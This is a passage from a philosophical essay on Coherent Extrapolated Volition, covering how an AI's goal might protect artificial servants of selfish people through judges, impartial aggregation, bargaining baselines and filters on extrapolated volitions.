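The restriction is there because people who look at an outcome will want to adjust it. The ancient Greeks in Arbital's example might run CEV, see a future without glorious deaths, and overrule it in horror. If they refused to look, they might miss a technical fault that turned them into paperclips. The entry's compromise is to let one person look and answer 1 or 0, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what that person saw.

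A Last Judge would have a hard job even if nobody were tempted to cheat. Yudkowsky imagines an American of 1800 looking at the year 2000. An abolitionist would be glad to see slavery gone, but most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. The judge would have to distinguish this misplaced horror from justified horror at something like a household of miserable servants.

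A judge who rejects the servants is also applying the altruistic standard that the programmers were forbidden to write down, and whoever appoints the judge influences that standard. Defenders can reply that this influence is small, because one yes-or-no answer supplies one bit of information, far too little to design a future. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts at an initial dynamic, and he calculates that choosing among three supplies 1.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen attempts would supply 4 bits, and he thinks designers should be extremely reluctant to go that far, because trying procedures until one produces a result they like is a slow way of steering. He does not rule out built-in altruism entirely, since he lists a push toward altruism among the options for a later attempt.

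Unlike a rule, a judge can look at a particular outcome and notice what is wrong with it, so nobody has to define suffering or concern in advance. But he can't repair an outcome that is excellent for humans and terrible for their servants. Stopping it may do great harm if a less careful project is about to finish, and Yudkowsky says it might be better to continue than to let humanity perish. The judge may also fail. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that damage the mind of anyone who looks at it. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that even with such a safeguard, it is just as urgent to work out what goal an AI should have.

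In a later version of the check, Arbital replaces the judge with the extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the project. They too may only accept or reject the result. The entry's justification is that fairness does not oblige contributors to run a machine they would regret having built. This limits what faithful extrapolation requires of designers, who have no duty to build a machine that grants Victor's wishes even if they have no right to alter them.

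### What an egoist would agree to

The consent argument is about getting people to cooperate before the machine is built. Contented Victor has no reason to support a design that replaces his will with a kinder one. The machine would act for a version of him that he does not recognise, and he might try to sabotage it or fund a rival. One of Yudkowsky's stated aims for CEV is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. If everyone's volition counts, and the programmers don't correct anyone's to suit themselves, Victor at least gets a share in the outcome.

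A selfish person might want more than a share. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks a third party for advice about Dennis, and says he will delete that person's name from the advice before reading it. Even a completely selfish adviser would then tell him to ignore people like Dennis, because the adviser can't claim the world for himself and gains nothing from Dennis ruling it.

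Arbital compares CEV to a scientific method that two rivals can share. Millikan thinks an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it weighs 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI with the other's figure built in, and both would dislike a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But they could agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, and let it work out the mass. Agreement is easiest before anyone knows the answer. In the same way, people who disagree about values might agree to extrapolate everyone's volition.

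The comparison fits people who disagree about the same question. Millikan and Nannikan both want to know the mass of the electron, but Victor wants things to go well for himself and has no rival theory about what is good for everyone. The entry itself says that different people may not have the same moral questions in mind. An agreement with Victor is therefore a bargain, and whether he accepts it depends on what he could get without it.

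A reader commenting on Arbital's entry argues that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If the purpose is to prevent conflict, the reader says, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that he has no incentive to defect. If Victor were rich enough to build a superintelligence that served only him, an equal share might not keep him from defecting.

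One reply is that a superintelligence could create so much wealth that there would be little left to fight over. The reader accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives, but not for people with strong preferences about the world as a whole, because their plans will compete for the same resources. This counts in Victor's favour, since if his wants are limited, he may be easier to satisfy than two altruists with different visions of the universe.

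But the argument justifies protecting only people who can object. One reason Arbital gives for leaving animals out of the extrapolation base is that they aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry about it. That may be sensible for keeping the peace among humans, but it does not protect Victor's servants. The argument also allows some restrictions on Victor. He might gladly accept a rule that nobody's machine may harm another person, for the same reason that a selfish man supports laws against theft. He would have no such reason to extend the rule to artificial servants, since he does not expect to become one.

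### A good that leaves him cold

Railton gives a reason to doubt any claim by designers that altruism would be good for Victor himself. He holds that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. Denying this, he says, would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this view internalism about a person's good, which Sarch (2010) describes as roughly the claim that something can intrinsically add to a person's well-being only if the person is capable of caring about it.

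*Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) supports a version of the view with the case of Samia, who writes for a newspaper only to earn a living. Writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and doesn't seem important to her. It is very hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself. If designers put contented Victor into a life of generosity that he found dull and pointless, it would be just as hard to believe that the generosity was good for him.

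They could answer that they would first change him so that he enjoyed it. Hawkins leaves room for this, because she applies her condition only to goods that a person already has. A future good may require a person to change, and her best choice may be one she does not now recognise as good at all. So a Victor who had come to love other people might have a better life than the present Victor, even though the prospect does not appeal to him now, but somebody would still have to show that it was better for him.

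Connie Rosati's version of internalism gives the actual Victor more say. Roughly, something is good for him only if an improved Victor would care about it on his behalf, and he, thinking calmly, would care what that improved Victor thought. He could then refuse advice from a Victor whom somebody had made sympathetic, but he might equally refuse it from a Victor who knew everything. Norlin (1995) reports in a review that Rosati used the link between a person's good and what she cares about to attack ideal-advisor theories. A strict enough version of the argument would therefore count against extrapolation as well as built-in altruism.

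Some philosophers don't accept any form of internalism. Sarch examines five arguments that Rosati offers for it and concludes that none succeeds. Hawkins does not claim to argue for it directly, and thinks philosophers' intuitions about it may be irreconcilable. The case of Samia is persuasive, but someone who believes that friendship or kindness improves any life, whether or not the person cares about it, will say that Victor's life lacks something.

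Even if internalism is true, it would only prevent designers from saying they took his servants away, or made him stop wanting them, for his own benefit. They could still say they did it for the servants' benefit.

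## The case for leaving people selfish and combining them impartially

Designers who worry about what Victor might do to other people can leave his wishes alone and put the concern for others into the rule that combines his wishes with everybody else's. Similarly, a fair judge can divide an estate between two greedy brothers without needing either to be generous.

In Arbital's example, two people ask for juice, and a helper can bring only one kind. He should bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, he should look for one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and use something like a coin toss to decide which person gets the kind they like. This method doesn't require either person to care whether the other is thirsty.

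The designers still impose the value that everyone counts, but they impose it on the machine and leave Victor's character unchanged.

### Dennis and four people like him

The hard case for an impartial rule is Dennis, the man who wants to own the world. Yudkowsky's answer was to accept advice only with the adviser's name deleted. He has noticed that people who cite Dennis as an objection to CEV always speak on Dennis's behalf and have never asked for the world themselves. Anyone who did ask for it would face objections too.

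An example with invented numbers shows why the answer works even if everyone is like Dennis. Five egoists score each outcome from 0 to 100 by how well it serves them. Each gives 100 to owning everything himself, 0 to someone else owning everything, and 60 to an equal split. The equal split scores as high as 60 because his first house and first thousand dinners matter more to him than later ones.

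| Outcome | Dennis | The other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis owns everything | 100 | 0 each | 100 |
| One of the others owns everything | 0 | 100 for the owner, 0 for the rest | 100 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 each | 300 |

Equal shares win even though nobody in the group cares about fairness. They have the highest total, and they beat any single owner by four votes to one. They also beat drawing lots for the world, since a one-in-five chance of 100 is worth only 20.

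Equal shares would not win with every set of numbers. If each man enjoyed dominating the others so much that an equal share scored only 15, all five would rather draw lots for everything. Dennis could also win by exaggerating. If he multiplied his own scores by ten, his owning everything would total 1,000 and equal shares only 840. The designers therefore have to choose a common scale for everyone's scores, for instance by setting each person's best outcome at 100 and worst at 0.

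John Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem offers a mathematical argument for adding up people's scores. In a comment on the LessWrong post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), Qiaochu_Yuan suggests that it matters more here than the theorem of Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Harsanyi assumed more about preferences, namely that each person and the group as a whole choose consistently among risky prospects, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. He proved that the group's score must then be a weighted sum of the members' scores. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it would allow a weight of 1 for Dennis and 0 for everybody else.

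### Why people have to want something for themselves

If two people are choosing a restaurant and each wants only to go where the other wants to go, neither has a preference that could settle the choice. Similarly, an impartial rule for combining people's wishes can't determine an outcome if everyone's only wish is that other people's wishes come true.

Write s₁ for how good an outcome is for the first person's own life, and u₁ for how much she wants it once she has taken the other person into account. Let a, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight she gives to what he wants, and suppose that he gives the same weight to what she wants:

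u₁ = (1 − a)s₁ + a·u₂

u₂ = (1 − a)s₂ + a·u₁

Each line refers to the other. Putting the second into the first gives

u₁ = (1 − a)s₁ + a(1 − a)s₂ + a²·u₁

and collecting the u₁ terms on the left gives

(1 − a²)u₁ = (1 − a)(s₁ + a·s₂)

Since 1 − a² is (1 − a)(1 + a), both sides can be divided by it as long as a is less than 1:

u₁ = (s₁ + a·s₂)/(1 + a)

When a is 0, she is an egoist and u₁ is just s₁. When a is one half, she counts his good half as much as her own. As a approaches 1, she comes close to counting the two equally. At exactly 1, both people's own good drops out of the original equations, leaving u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = u₁, which any number satisfies as long as it is the same for both.

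Yudkowsky made the same point when a reader asked whether his moral philosophy told him that what he wants is what everyone else wants. He replied, "Where would be the base-case recursion?" A computer procedure that calls itself never finishes unless it has a base case, a simple case it can answer without calling itself again. In the equations, the base case is s, a person's own good. Yudkowsky added that he does value other people getting what they want, but as one value among many.

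This argument for selfishness is weaker than it may seem. The equations break down only because each person cares about what the other *wants*. If each cared wholly about the other's good, then u₁ would be s₂ and u₂ would be s₁, and the machine would have two well-defined utilities to combine. An impartial rule can therefore work without selfish people, as long as their lives can go well or badly. This is true even of a completely selfless person, who can still be cold or hungry.

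The algebra gives a better reason for attending to self-interest when one person is kinder than the other. If both have the same a, then u₁ + u₂ equals s₁ + s₂, so their kindness doesn't affect the total. Now suppose the first person, Nora, has an a of one half, and the second, Victor, has an a of 0. Nora's score is ½s₁ + ½s₂ and Victor's is s₂, so the total is ½s₁ + 1½s₂. Victor's good counts three times as much as Nora's only because she cares about him and he doesn't care about her.

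A designer could avoid this by having the machine add up only what is good for each person. The designer would then have to separate what Nora wants for herself from what she wants for others, which philosophers have tried to do for other reasons.

Mark Overvold argued in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980) that if a person's good is whatever she most wants when fully informed, nobody can knowingly sacrifice herself. Suppose Nora gives Victor a kidney, knowing all the risks and wanting to do this more than anything else she could do. By that definition, the operation was the best thing for her, so it wasn't a sacrifice. Overvold proposed counting only a person's desires for states of affairs that require her own existence. Nora's wish to be free of pain then counts towards her good, but her wish for Victor's recovery doesn't, because he could recover in a world where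 she had never existed. This test is easy to get around, because her wish to be *the person who saves Victor* passes it even though it is hardly selfish.

The same confusion can arise in CEV. A machine that considered only Nora's volition would find that she wanted Victor to have the kidney, and would record no loss.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin worried about counting some people twice. He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Suppose 50 people want to go to the theatre, 40 want to swim, and 20 admire swimmers. The theatre wins by 50 to 40 on personal preferences, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 if the admirers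 count. Each swimmer then benefits from the admirers' preferences as well as his own. Dworkin was concerned above all with prejudice, where the external preference is that a despised group should get less.

Harsanyi separated people's personal preferences from their ethical preferences, which they have when they think impersonally, as if they had an equal chance of finding themselves in anyone's position. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he also left out antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, when adding up people's preferences. He thought a sadist still belonged to the moral community, but he excluded the hostile part of the sadist's personality from it.

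Harsanyi's exclusion would remove spiteful Victor's pleasure in his servants' misery, but it would not affect contented Victor, who wishes the servants no harm and just wants the housework done.

Applying Dworkin's distinction strictly would be worse for the servants than using no filter at all. Nora's wish that they should not suffer is an external preference, so a machine that counted only what people wanted for themselves would ignore it, and she may have been the only person in the extrapolation base who minded. Dworkin was writing about citizens, who, unlike the servants, each have a vote. To correct the unfairness to Nora and keep her concern for the servants, a designer would have to treat her wishes about voters differently from her wishes about outsiders.

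### What slightly generous people can buy together

An impartial rule can also produce quite altruistic outcomes even when people have very little altruism. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* applies the economic idea of a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it, to things people value on moral grounds.

Suppose a hundred people each have one unit of wealth. If a person spends his unit on himself, it is worth 1 to him. If he spends it on a shared moral good, such as a refuge for animals, it is worth 0.05 to each of the hundred, including him. Acting alone, each person spends his unit on himself. But if a tax makes all of them pay for the refuge, each gets 100 × 0.05, or 5. They would therefore all vote for the tax, even though they are twenty times as interested in themselves as in animals. If one of them were Contented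 Victor, who gets nothing from the refuge, he would vote against it, but the others would still come out ahead without his money.

Each of them would like the others to pay while he keeps his own unit, so somebody has to collect the tax. Forethought concludes that power should be spread as widely as possible, as long as people can still coordinate on a large scale. This counts against futures in which individuals fully control their own resources, and against worlds with millions of independent states and no way to compel contributions. It also supports Yudkowsky's choice of a collective procedure over a separate wish for each person, since separate wishes would leave the refuge unbuilt.

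The benefit depends on how many people are slightly generous. With a weight of 0.05, each contributor gains only if more than twenty people contribute. The impartial rule can add up small amounts of concern for animals or artificial minds, but it can't create concern where people have none.

### The selfish majority

In 2004, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people were nice, or cared about being nice, or would come to care when extrapolated. He thought that might be enough to account for all the famous cases of kindness people like to remember. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80 per cent from voting to send themselves to hell. But they might vote for a rule letting anyone with computing power do anything they liked with it, including creating innocent, conscious beings and torturing them. Only the 20 per cent who cared about fairness would lose anything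 by the rule, so it would pass.

Deleting the adviser's name would not stop this, because the rule about computing power names nobody and treats every voter alike. Yudkowsky also feared that the majority might rewrite the initial dynamic to include only themselves. They could do that without names too, by excluding "anyone who objects to what we do with our computers".

Suppose Dennis and his four companions each get a household of suffering servants, and this raises each one's score from 60 to 70. The total goes from 300 to 350, so the change counts as an improvement under the rule. This holds even if a single servant's life scores minus 500, because the total leaves out the servants. If one servant is included, the total falls to minus 150. An egoist who thought he had an equal chance of being any of the six would ban the servants. So an impartial rule can protect a servant from completely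 selfish people, but only if the rule covers the servant.

One remedy is to count everyone who can be hurt, but this has problems too. If created minds had votes, someone could build a billion minds that agreed with him. Arbital raises other objections when it considers adding mammals to the extrapolation base. Extrapolated animals might want very strange things, and might vote to become emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Including them might also make a mistake permanent. Arbital argues that if people really ought to give animals a say, human volitions will decide to do so after enough thought. This is reassuring only if most extrapolated humans care about animals, which they don't in the selfish-majority scenario.

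Arbital's version of the scenario raises the proportion to 90 per cent, who would cheerfully vote for a world in which they had rights but could legally own artificial people as slaves. The entry considers the reasons the project's sponsors might have for handing control to everyone, and rejects each of them. Being fair to the 90 per cent would mean being unfair to the artificial people. The sponsors would not be betraying supporters, because the 90 per cent had neither supported the project nor even permitted it. Nor could the sponsors tell themselves that they were deferring to a wiser process, since they would judge the result worse than what they would have chosen.

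The second of these depends on the public paying little attention to the project. That might change if people learned that their votes would count only if those votes turned out to be kind. A sponsor who needed the public's permission would then have to choose between keeping a promise to the voters and protecting beings who did not yet exist. Arbital proposes a check by the project's contributors, with a filtered extrapolation as a fallback.

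### When a minority can block the majority

A kind minority might prevail before that check is needed if its members care more about the decision than the majority does. Arbital borrows a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devised it for people unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, and delegates who care a great deal about one decision can use much of their limited influence on it. In CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of moral theories.

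Suppose a hundred people have 100 points of influence each, and the question is whether to allow households of suffering servants. Ninety people are mildly in favour, but they spend only 1 point each because machines without feelings could do the work nearly as well. The other ten are horrified and spend 50 points each, so they win easily, by 500 points to 90.

Now suppose the ninety love being emperors of their own small worlds, and nothing else gives them the same satisfaction. Each spends 60 points, for a total of 5,400. The ten have only 1,000 points between them, so they can block the ninety only if the ninety spend fewer than about 11 points each.

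Arbital expects the treatment of animals to be like the first case. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide whatever they wanted, so a small number of determined vegans should be enough to prevent it. The 2004 essay also favours objectors, because Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to counter an agreement than to create one. If the machine counted objections double, the ninety would need more than 22 points each to outweigh them, so emperors at 60 points each would still win.

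Even if the ten win, they have used half of their influence on the servants. Each has 50 points left for everything else, while each of the ninety still has 99. This is the same problem Nora had, with points instead of kidneys. Arbital calls it "pretty reasonable" that people who want to protect animals should have to use some of their bargaining strength to do it, because programmers trying to be fair have no special reason to listen to them over anyone else. That seems right between two humans who disagree. It is harder to defend from the animal's side, since the animal's safety depends on what else its protectors want to use their points on.

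### Bargaining with people who want to hurt others

Delegates who bargain need to know what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's model, they negotiate as if one vote drawn at random would decide the outcome, although it won't. This random-dictator baseline gives small groups something to trade, because even a tiny group's vote might be drawn.

Thomas Cederborg, who works on what goal an AI should have, noticed that this baseline gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. Yudkowsky restated the objection in a note he added to Arbital's entry in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in Hell, and that anyone outside the 1 per cent would create Heaven for all. With Heaven scored at 1, nothing at 0 and Hell at minus 100, an ordinary person who expects a random draw has a 99 per cent chance of 1 and a 1 per cent chance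 of minus 100. The expected value is 0.99 − 1, or minus 0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so if the spiteful 1 per cent offer to give up Hell in exchange for all the resources in the universe, everyone else should accept, even though they would be left with nothing. If there were half as many spiteful people, the expected value would be about 0.5, and they could demand roughly half of what makes Heaven good. If there were twice as many, it would be about minus 1, and they could insist on an outcome much worse than nothing for everyone else.

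Cederborg's own example, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, is a small group of fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. The fanatics would settle for a nearly certain lesser punishment, and the heretics' delegates would agree to it to avoid even a small chance of the worst. The lesser punishment can be as bad as the fanatics like, provided that the machine can devise something far worse. In one version, the machine creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that he will care about them as much as possible, and tortures them. A reviewer of the post pointed out that the problem could arise on a much smaller scale, with five people, some cake and some spanking, if one of the five is a sadist.

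The objection concerns spite, and ordinary selfishness has a much weaker effect. Replace the spiteful 1 per cent with egoists who would take everything and leave the rest of the world with nothing. The random draw is then worth 0.99 to an ordinary person, so the egoists can demand only about a hundredth of what he has. Among Dennis and his companions, the draw is worth 20 to each man, and all five gladly swap it for an equal share. The exception is an egoist whose favourite pastime is terrible for others. If he needed human captives for it, he would have as much bargaining power as a fanatic, even if he hated no one.

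Yudkowsky accepted the objection as more than enough reason to avoid this baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Nobody noticed the problem for over a decade, and Cederborg draws a similar lesson from that.

It is less clear what should replace the random draw. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* warns that without the draw, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it wanted to everyone else. A 2025 sequel, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers the Condorcet criterion, a standard test of voting rules. It requires a rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. If 51 per cent of people agree about everything, their favourite option wins every such vote, and the other 49 per cent have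 no bargaining power.

Designers could instead have the machine switch itself off if the delegates fail to agree. Then a fanatic could no longer threaten anyone with Hell. But if everyone had to agree, he could still block every good outcome and leave the heretics with nothing.

Excluding the fanatics would protect the heretics better. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* asks why designers shouldn't do this, and answers that excluding people, or building in a morality, makes it harder for everyone to agree on what the machine should do. Another commenter thinks the post reveals a faulty design, because nobody should gain by trying to harm others. He suggests letting people erase all knowledge of their existence from other people's minds, and forbidding any outcome that includes someone who doesn't consent to being there. Cederborg agrees that these constraints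 would prevent some bad outcomes. The consent rule would also protect Victor's servants, if the machine asked them, but a designer who built it in would no longer be leaving the matter to the voters.

### Who gets how much

An impartial rule also has to set how much each person counts. Most versions of CEV give every living human an equal say, and Arbital's entry defends this as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Including only "people who are still alive" is simple, and the dead can't complain about being left out. Small children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't complain effectively either, but the entry includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems more like the behaviour of a jerk than ignoring the dead does, and partly because their relatives might take offence.

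A critic commenting on the entry doubts that equal weights stand out from the alternatives. He imagines five people who each want a different weighting. The first wants equal weight for every living person, and the second wants it for every creature whose volition a machine could plausibly extrapolate. The third, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to people's present influence. The fourth, who is old-fashioned, would count everyone who has ever lived, and the fifth, who has many children, would count future generations. He thinks none of these is so obvious that nobody could argue for another.

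He then supposes that he becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and doesn't want to be a jerk. He could divide everything equally among living humans or leave everything where it is, but people would have fair objections to both. Someone replies, "I doubt it will satisfy you", and refers him to the entry's sections on selfish majorities and on including everyone.

The reply probably didn't satisfy him. Those parts of the entry explain why the designers might include a small child, but not why a rich investor should accept the same weight as the child. They even partly support the investor, since under Arbital's proposal the contributors' volitions would vote on whether to run the result, weighted by how much each person contributed.

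The five egoists had no such dispute, because none of them owned anything at first. Suppose that Dennis already owns nine-tenths of the world and scores his position at 95. Equal shares would still give the highest total score, but they would lower his own by 35 points. His companions would advise an equal split, and so would Dennis if he didn't know which of the five he was. But he does know, and if he is building the machine, he has no selfish reason to make it impartial.

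## The case for building altruism in

An impartial rule protects Victor's servants only if enough voters care about them. Designers who don't want to rely on that can build some concern for others into the machine.

### Lives without a vote

Yudkowsky hopes that humanity's future will contain trillions, quadrillions or octillions of lives, which he says might seem far weightier than the six billion people alive when he wrote. If only one trillion more people ever live, those six billion would be about 0.6 per cent of everyone affected by the machine, yet CEV would give them all the votes. He says that the six billion "carry the seed complexity" of what comes later, and that at least some key decisions rightfully belong to them. That explains why living people should have a vote, but not why everyone else's suffering should matter only if the voters happen to mind it.

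Human infants can't protect themselves by voting either. If a machine extrapolated a six-month-old strictly from his own psychology, he might not want to become an adult. Yudkowsky would rather leave the child's future to the majority, who would probably want him to grow up. Yudkowsky can rely on the majority here because nearly everyone cares about babies, but it is much less certain that they would care about artificial servants.

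The loss could also be permanent. Societies have abolished slavery partly because slaves resisted and partly because free people changed their minds. Neither is likely after a superintelligence has acted on humanity's extrapolated volition. The servants would be too weak to resist, and if Victor still wants them after extrapolation, he is unlikely to change his mind later, because the extrapolation already includes the changes of mind he would have had.

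This makes leaving out a needed protection worse than including an unnecessary one. A ban on tormenting artificial minds would barely restrict people who would have turned out kind, since they would have adopted one anyway, but it is the servants' only protection if people would have turned out selfish. Yudkowsky's objection that designers get rules wrong still applies, and a badly written ban could also be permanent, so the argument supports a small, simple protection over a complete theory of how to be good.

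Leaving altruism out would not make the machine neutral, since designers still have to decide whom to extrapolate, how far, and how to combine the results. Yudkowsky accepts that several satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He is content with any of them, as long as people end up in a "Nice Place to Live". A designer who has to pick one could reasonably pick one that is nice for the servants as well. Yudkowsky would call it gerrymandering to search for the option that best suited the designer, but the servants, not the designer, benefit when their suffering ends.

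### An initial push

Yudkowsky's fallback is the least definite of the proposals. If plain CEV gives a result the programmers refuse to run, he suggests extrapolating an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism or "transpersonal philosophy", an outlook that reaches beyond the individual self. The programmers could also extrapolate an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people in the "99% niceness bracket".

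He says a first failure means that the programmers demanded too little of themselves and must rethink their whole strategy. He considers anyone who needs more than three tries incompetent, even if they save the human species.

An initial push toward altruism changes only the starting point of extrapolation. Suppose the generic human gives a stranger's welfare a tenth of the weight he gives his own, and the programmers raise this to three-tenths. Further reflection may raise the weight again if he admires generosity, or return it to a tenth or lower if he concludes that a programmer tampered with him. Extrapolation can therefore correct a badly chosen push, but this also means the push doesn't guarantee the servants anything.

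The generic human would also replace everybody, so Nora, who is already kind, would lose her vote along with Victor. And somebody would have to decide what a generic human is like, including whether he has children or believes in God.

### The 2010 filter

In February 2010, a participant in an online discussion of CEV suggested testing people's extrapolated volitions instead of altering them. For each volition, the machine would imagine another human who took it into account unconditionally. The machine would exclude any volition that would ignore that human's own.

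The condition that she gets nothing in return is meant to exclude egoists who cooperate for their own gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. An egoist may cooperate if he thinks the other person's choice depends on his. Some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating even with a stranger, if the two reason alike. But if Nora will cooperate with Victor whatever he does, he gains nothing by cooperating with her, so he will do so only if he cares about her or feels he owes her something.

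The filter removes volitions, not whole people, which matters when the machine can't predict how someone will turn out. Suppose reluctant Victor has a 70 per cent chance of becoming kind and a 30 per cent chance of staying selfish. The machine would discard the selfish 30 per cent of his possible volitions and keep the rest.

The participant who suggested the filter called it something of a hack, but thought it might be needed because many people's fully considered values could be selfish, and then only a value judgment could rule them out. The participant thus openly admitted that the filter builds something in. It builds in less than a push does, because it doesn't specify what a good life is or what the remaining voters should want.

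Contented Victor fails the test. Nora would give weight to his wishes without asking for anything in return, and he would accept this while ignoring her wishes. He would also remain selfish after reflection, so his extrapolated volition would have no kinder part either.

Whether a conditional cooperator passes depends on his reasons. A shopkeeper who is honest only because cheated customers don't come back would cheat a customer who always came back, so he fails. If a man repays kindness because he thinks he should, he would repay Nora's, so he passes. He might still ignore anyone who had done nothing for him.

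The filter is harsher on a mother who cares only for her family. She might give her life for her children, which no egoist would do, but the filter excludes her if she doesn't care about Nora's wishes. How many people it excludes depends on how much concern "taking into account" requires. The mother may be unwilling to give up a holiday to save a stranger but willing to give up a cup of tea. If giving up the tea is enough, the filter excludes very few people, but if the designers require her to give up the holiday, it might exclude most of humanity.

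The humane slaveholder is kind to every human being and owns a hundred artificial minds, who are miserable. The filter tests only how he would treat another human, and he would gladly take Nora's wishes into account, so he passes. Yet he wants exactly what Victor wants, and the servants are no better off with him.

Changing "human" to "mind" would catch him. If his servants are built to obey, they already take his wishes into account unconditionally, while he ignores theirs. But the change would require the designers to decide which programs are minds. He could also replace the servants with ones who wanted only to do his housework, and then respect their wishes perfectly.

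### Two votes and a fallback

Arbital describes a longer process, which includes a filter, as a fallback in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish.

1. The machine extrapolates everyone on Earth, as though nobody were going to check the result.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and they vote yes or no on everyone's result.
3. If they vote yes, the machine carries that result out.
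4. If they vote no, it extrapolates everyone again, but discards whatever would disregard other people's volitions and welfare if it had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback, and if they vote yes, the machine carries it out.
6. If they vote no again, the machine shuts down safely. The designers then think again or follow a course that they agreed on beforehand.

Arbital suggests weighting the contributors' votes by some mixture of what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. On the last measure, a poor student who gave up her evenings might outweigh a billionaire who gave a tiny fraction of his wealth.

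The process has three possible results, so the two votes give the contributors at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same amount Yudkowsky allowed for three tries. The designers have more influence because they also write the filter.

An extrapolated person clever enough to foresee the vote might try to get past it. Victor and his friends could ask for a world without servants and plan to introduce them later. Even honest people might shape their wishes to please the contributors, who would then steer the result rather than only accept or reject it. So if any extrapolated person worries about the check, the machine deletes that worry and extrapolates them without it. It does the same before the second vote.

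The contributors might also vote strategically. If they scored everyone's result at 60 and expected the fallback, which will contain more people like themselves, to score 80, they would be tempted to reject a decent future to get a better one. The machine therefore removes any thought of the fallback, or of starting again after a shutdown, from their deliberations. They are supposed to judge only whether everyone's result is too horrible to allow.

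Deleting these thoughts makes the votes more honest but the extrapolation less faithful, because the machine is supposed to work out what people would want if they knew more, and the deletion hides something true from them. A man who behaves better when he expects others to judge him may do so out of respect for them, and he would lose that reason too.

Arbital describes the exclusion in step 4 as "poetic justice". If it is all right to act without regard for others, the designers may disregard the people who would do so, and if it isn't, those people have no grounds to complain. In the entry's example, Alice, who has contributed nothing, demands that the designers altruistically include the part of her that would act against them if it had the power. They can answer that they will try including it, but that she can't consistently rebuke them if they later take it out.

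This answers Alice, who appeals to a principle that she would break. But contented Victor can say that he wants to keep his vote without appealing to any principle, and poetic justice gives him no reason to stop wanting it. Reluctant Victor can object consistently, because he believes that ignoring other people is wrong and fears that with enough power he would do it anyway. So can Nora, who would never abuse power and thinks that even selfish people should have a vote. The argument shows only that some excluded people have no right to complain, not that the exclusion is fair.

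Arbital's fallback does better than the 2010 filter in some cases, depending on whom the entry means by "others".

| Person | 2010 filter | Arbital's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Contented egoist | Out | Out |
| Cooperates only when it pays | Out | Out |
| Repays kindness from conviction | In | In if he would also care about people who had done nothing for him |
| Mother who cares only for her family | Out, unless very slight concern is enough | Out, unless very slight concern or concern for her children is enough |
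| Humane slaveholder | In | In if "others" means humans, out if it includes artificial minds |

If "others" means humans, the fallback still includes the slaveholder, and a world full of people like him would ask for slavery again. The contributors would vote no a second time and the machine would shut down. No servants would be created to suffer, but humanity would get nothing from the machine. If "others" includes artificial minds, the fallback excludes the slaveholder and could produce something worth running. But then the designers have decided that artificial minds count, a question they might have hoped to leave to extrapolation.

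In either case, what happens to the servants depends on the contributors. Arbital assumes that the project's sponsors are in the kind minority. If Victor is its largest donor, the first vote may approve the households, in which case the machine will never reach the fallback.

### Choosing different voters

Designers could also choose whom to extrapolate. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a LessWrong post, proposes a small group of distinguished people, such as Nobel Prize winners, largely for practical reasons. Scanning seven billion brains in detail may be too expensive, and some people would refuse. If the designers disrupted the whole world to do it and the machine then shut itself down, nobody would want to try again. The post also argues that laureates would conflict with one another less than humanity as a whole does, and that people civilised enough to devote their lives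 to science are more likely to turn out kind.

The last reason is weak. As one commenter points out, laureates stand out mainly for their intelligence, and extrapolation is supposed to make everyone more intelligent anyway. The post even suggests leaving out winners of the Peace Prize, the prize most likely to have been awarded for helping others. It also concedes that a small group might come under the influence of one person or ideology.

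Another commenter suggests asking for volunteers and screening out sociopaths. This at least selects for the right trait, but it tests people before extrapolation. Reluctant Victor might fail the test today but become generous after fifty years of thought, and a volunteer might pass only because she had never considered being selfish. The 2010 filter and Arbital's fallback avoid this problem by testing the extrapolated volition.

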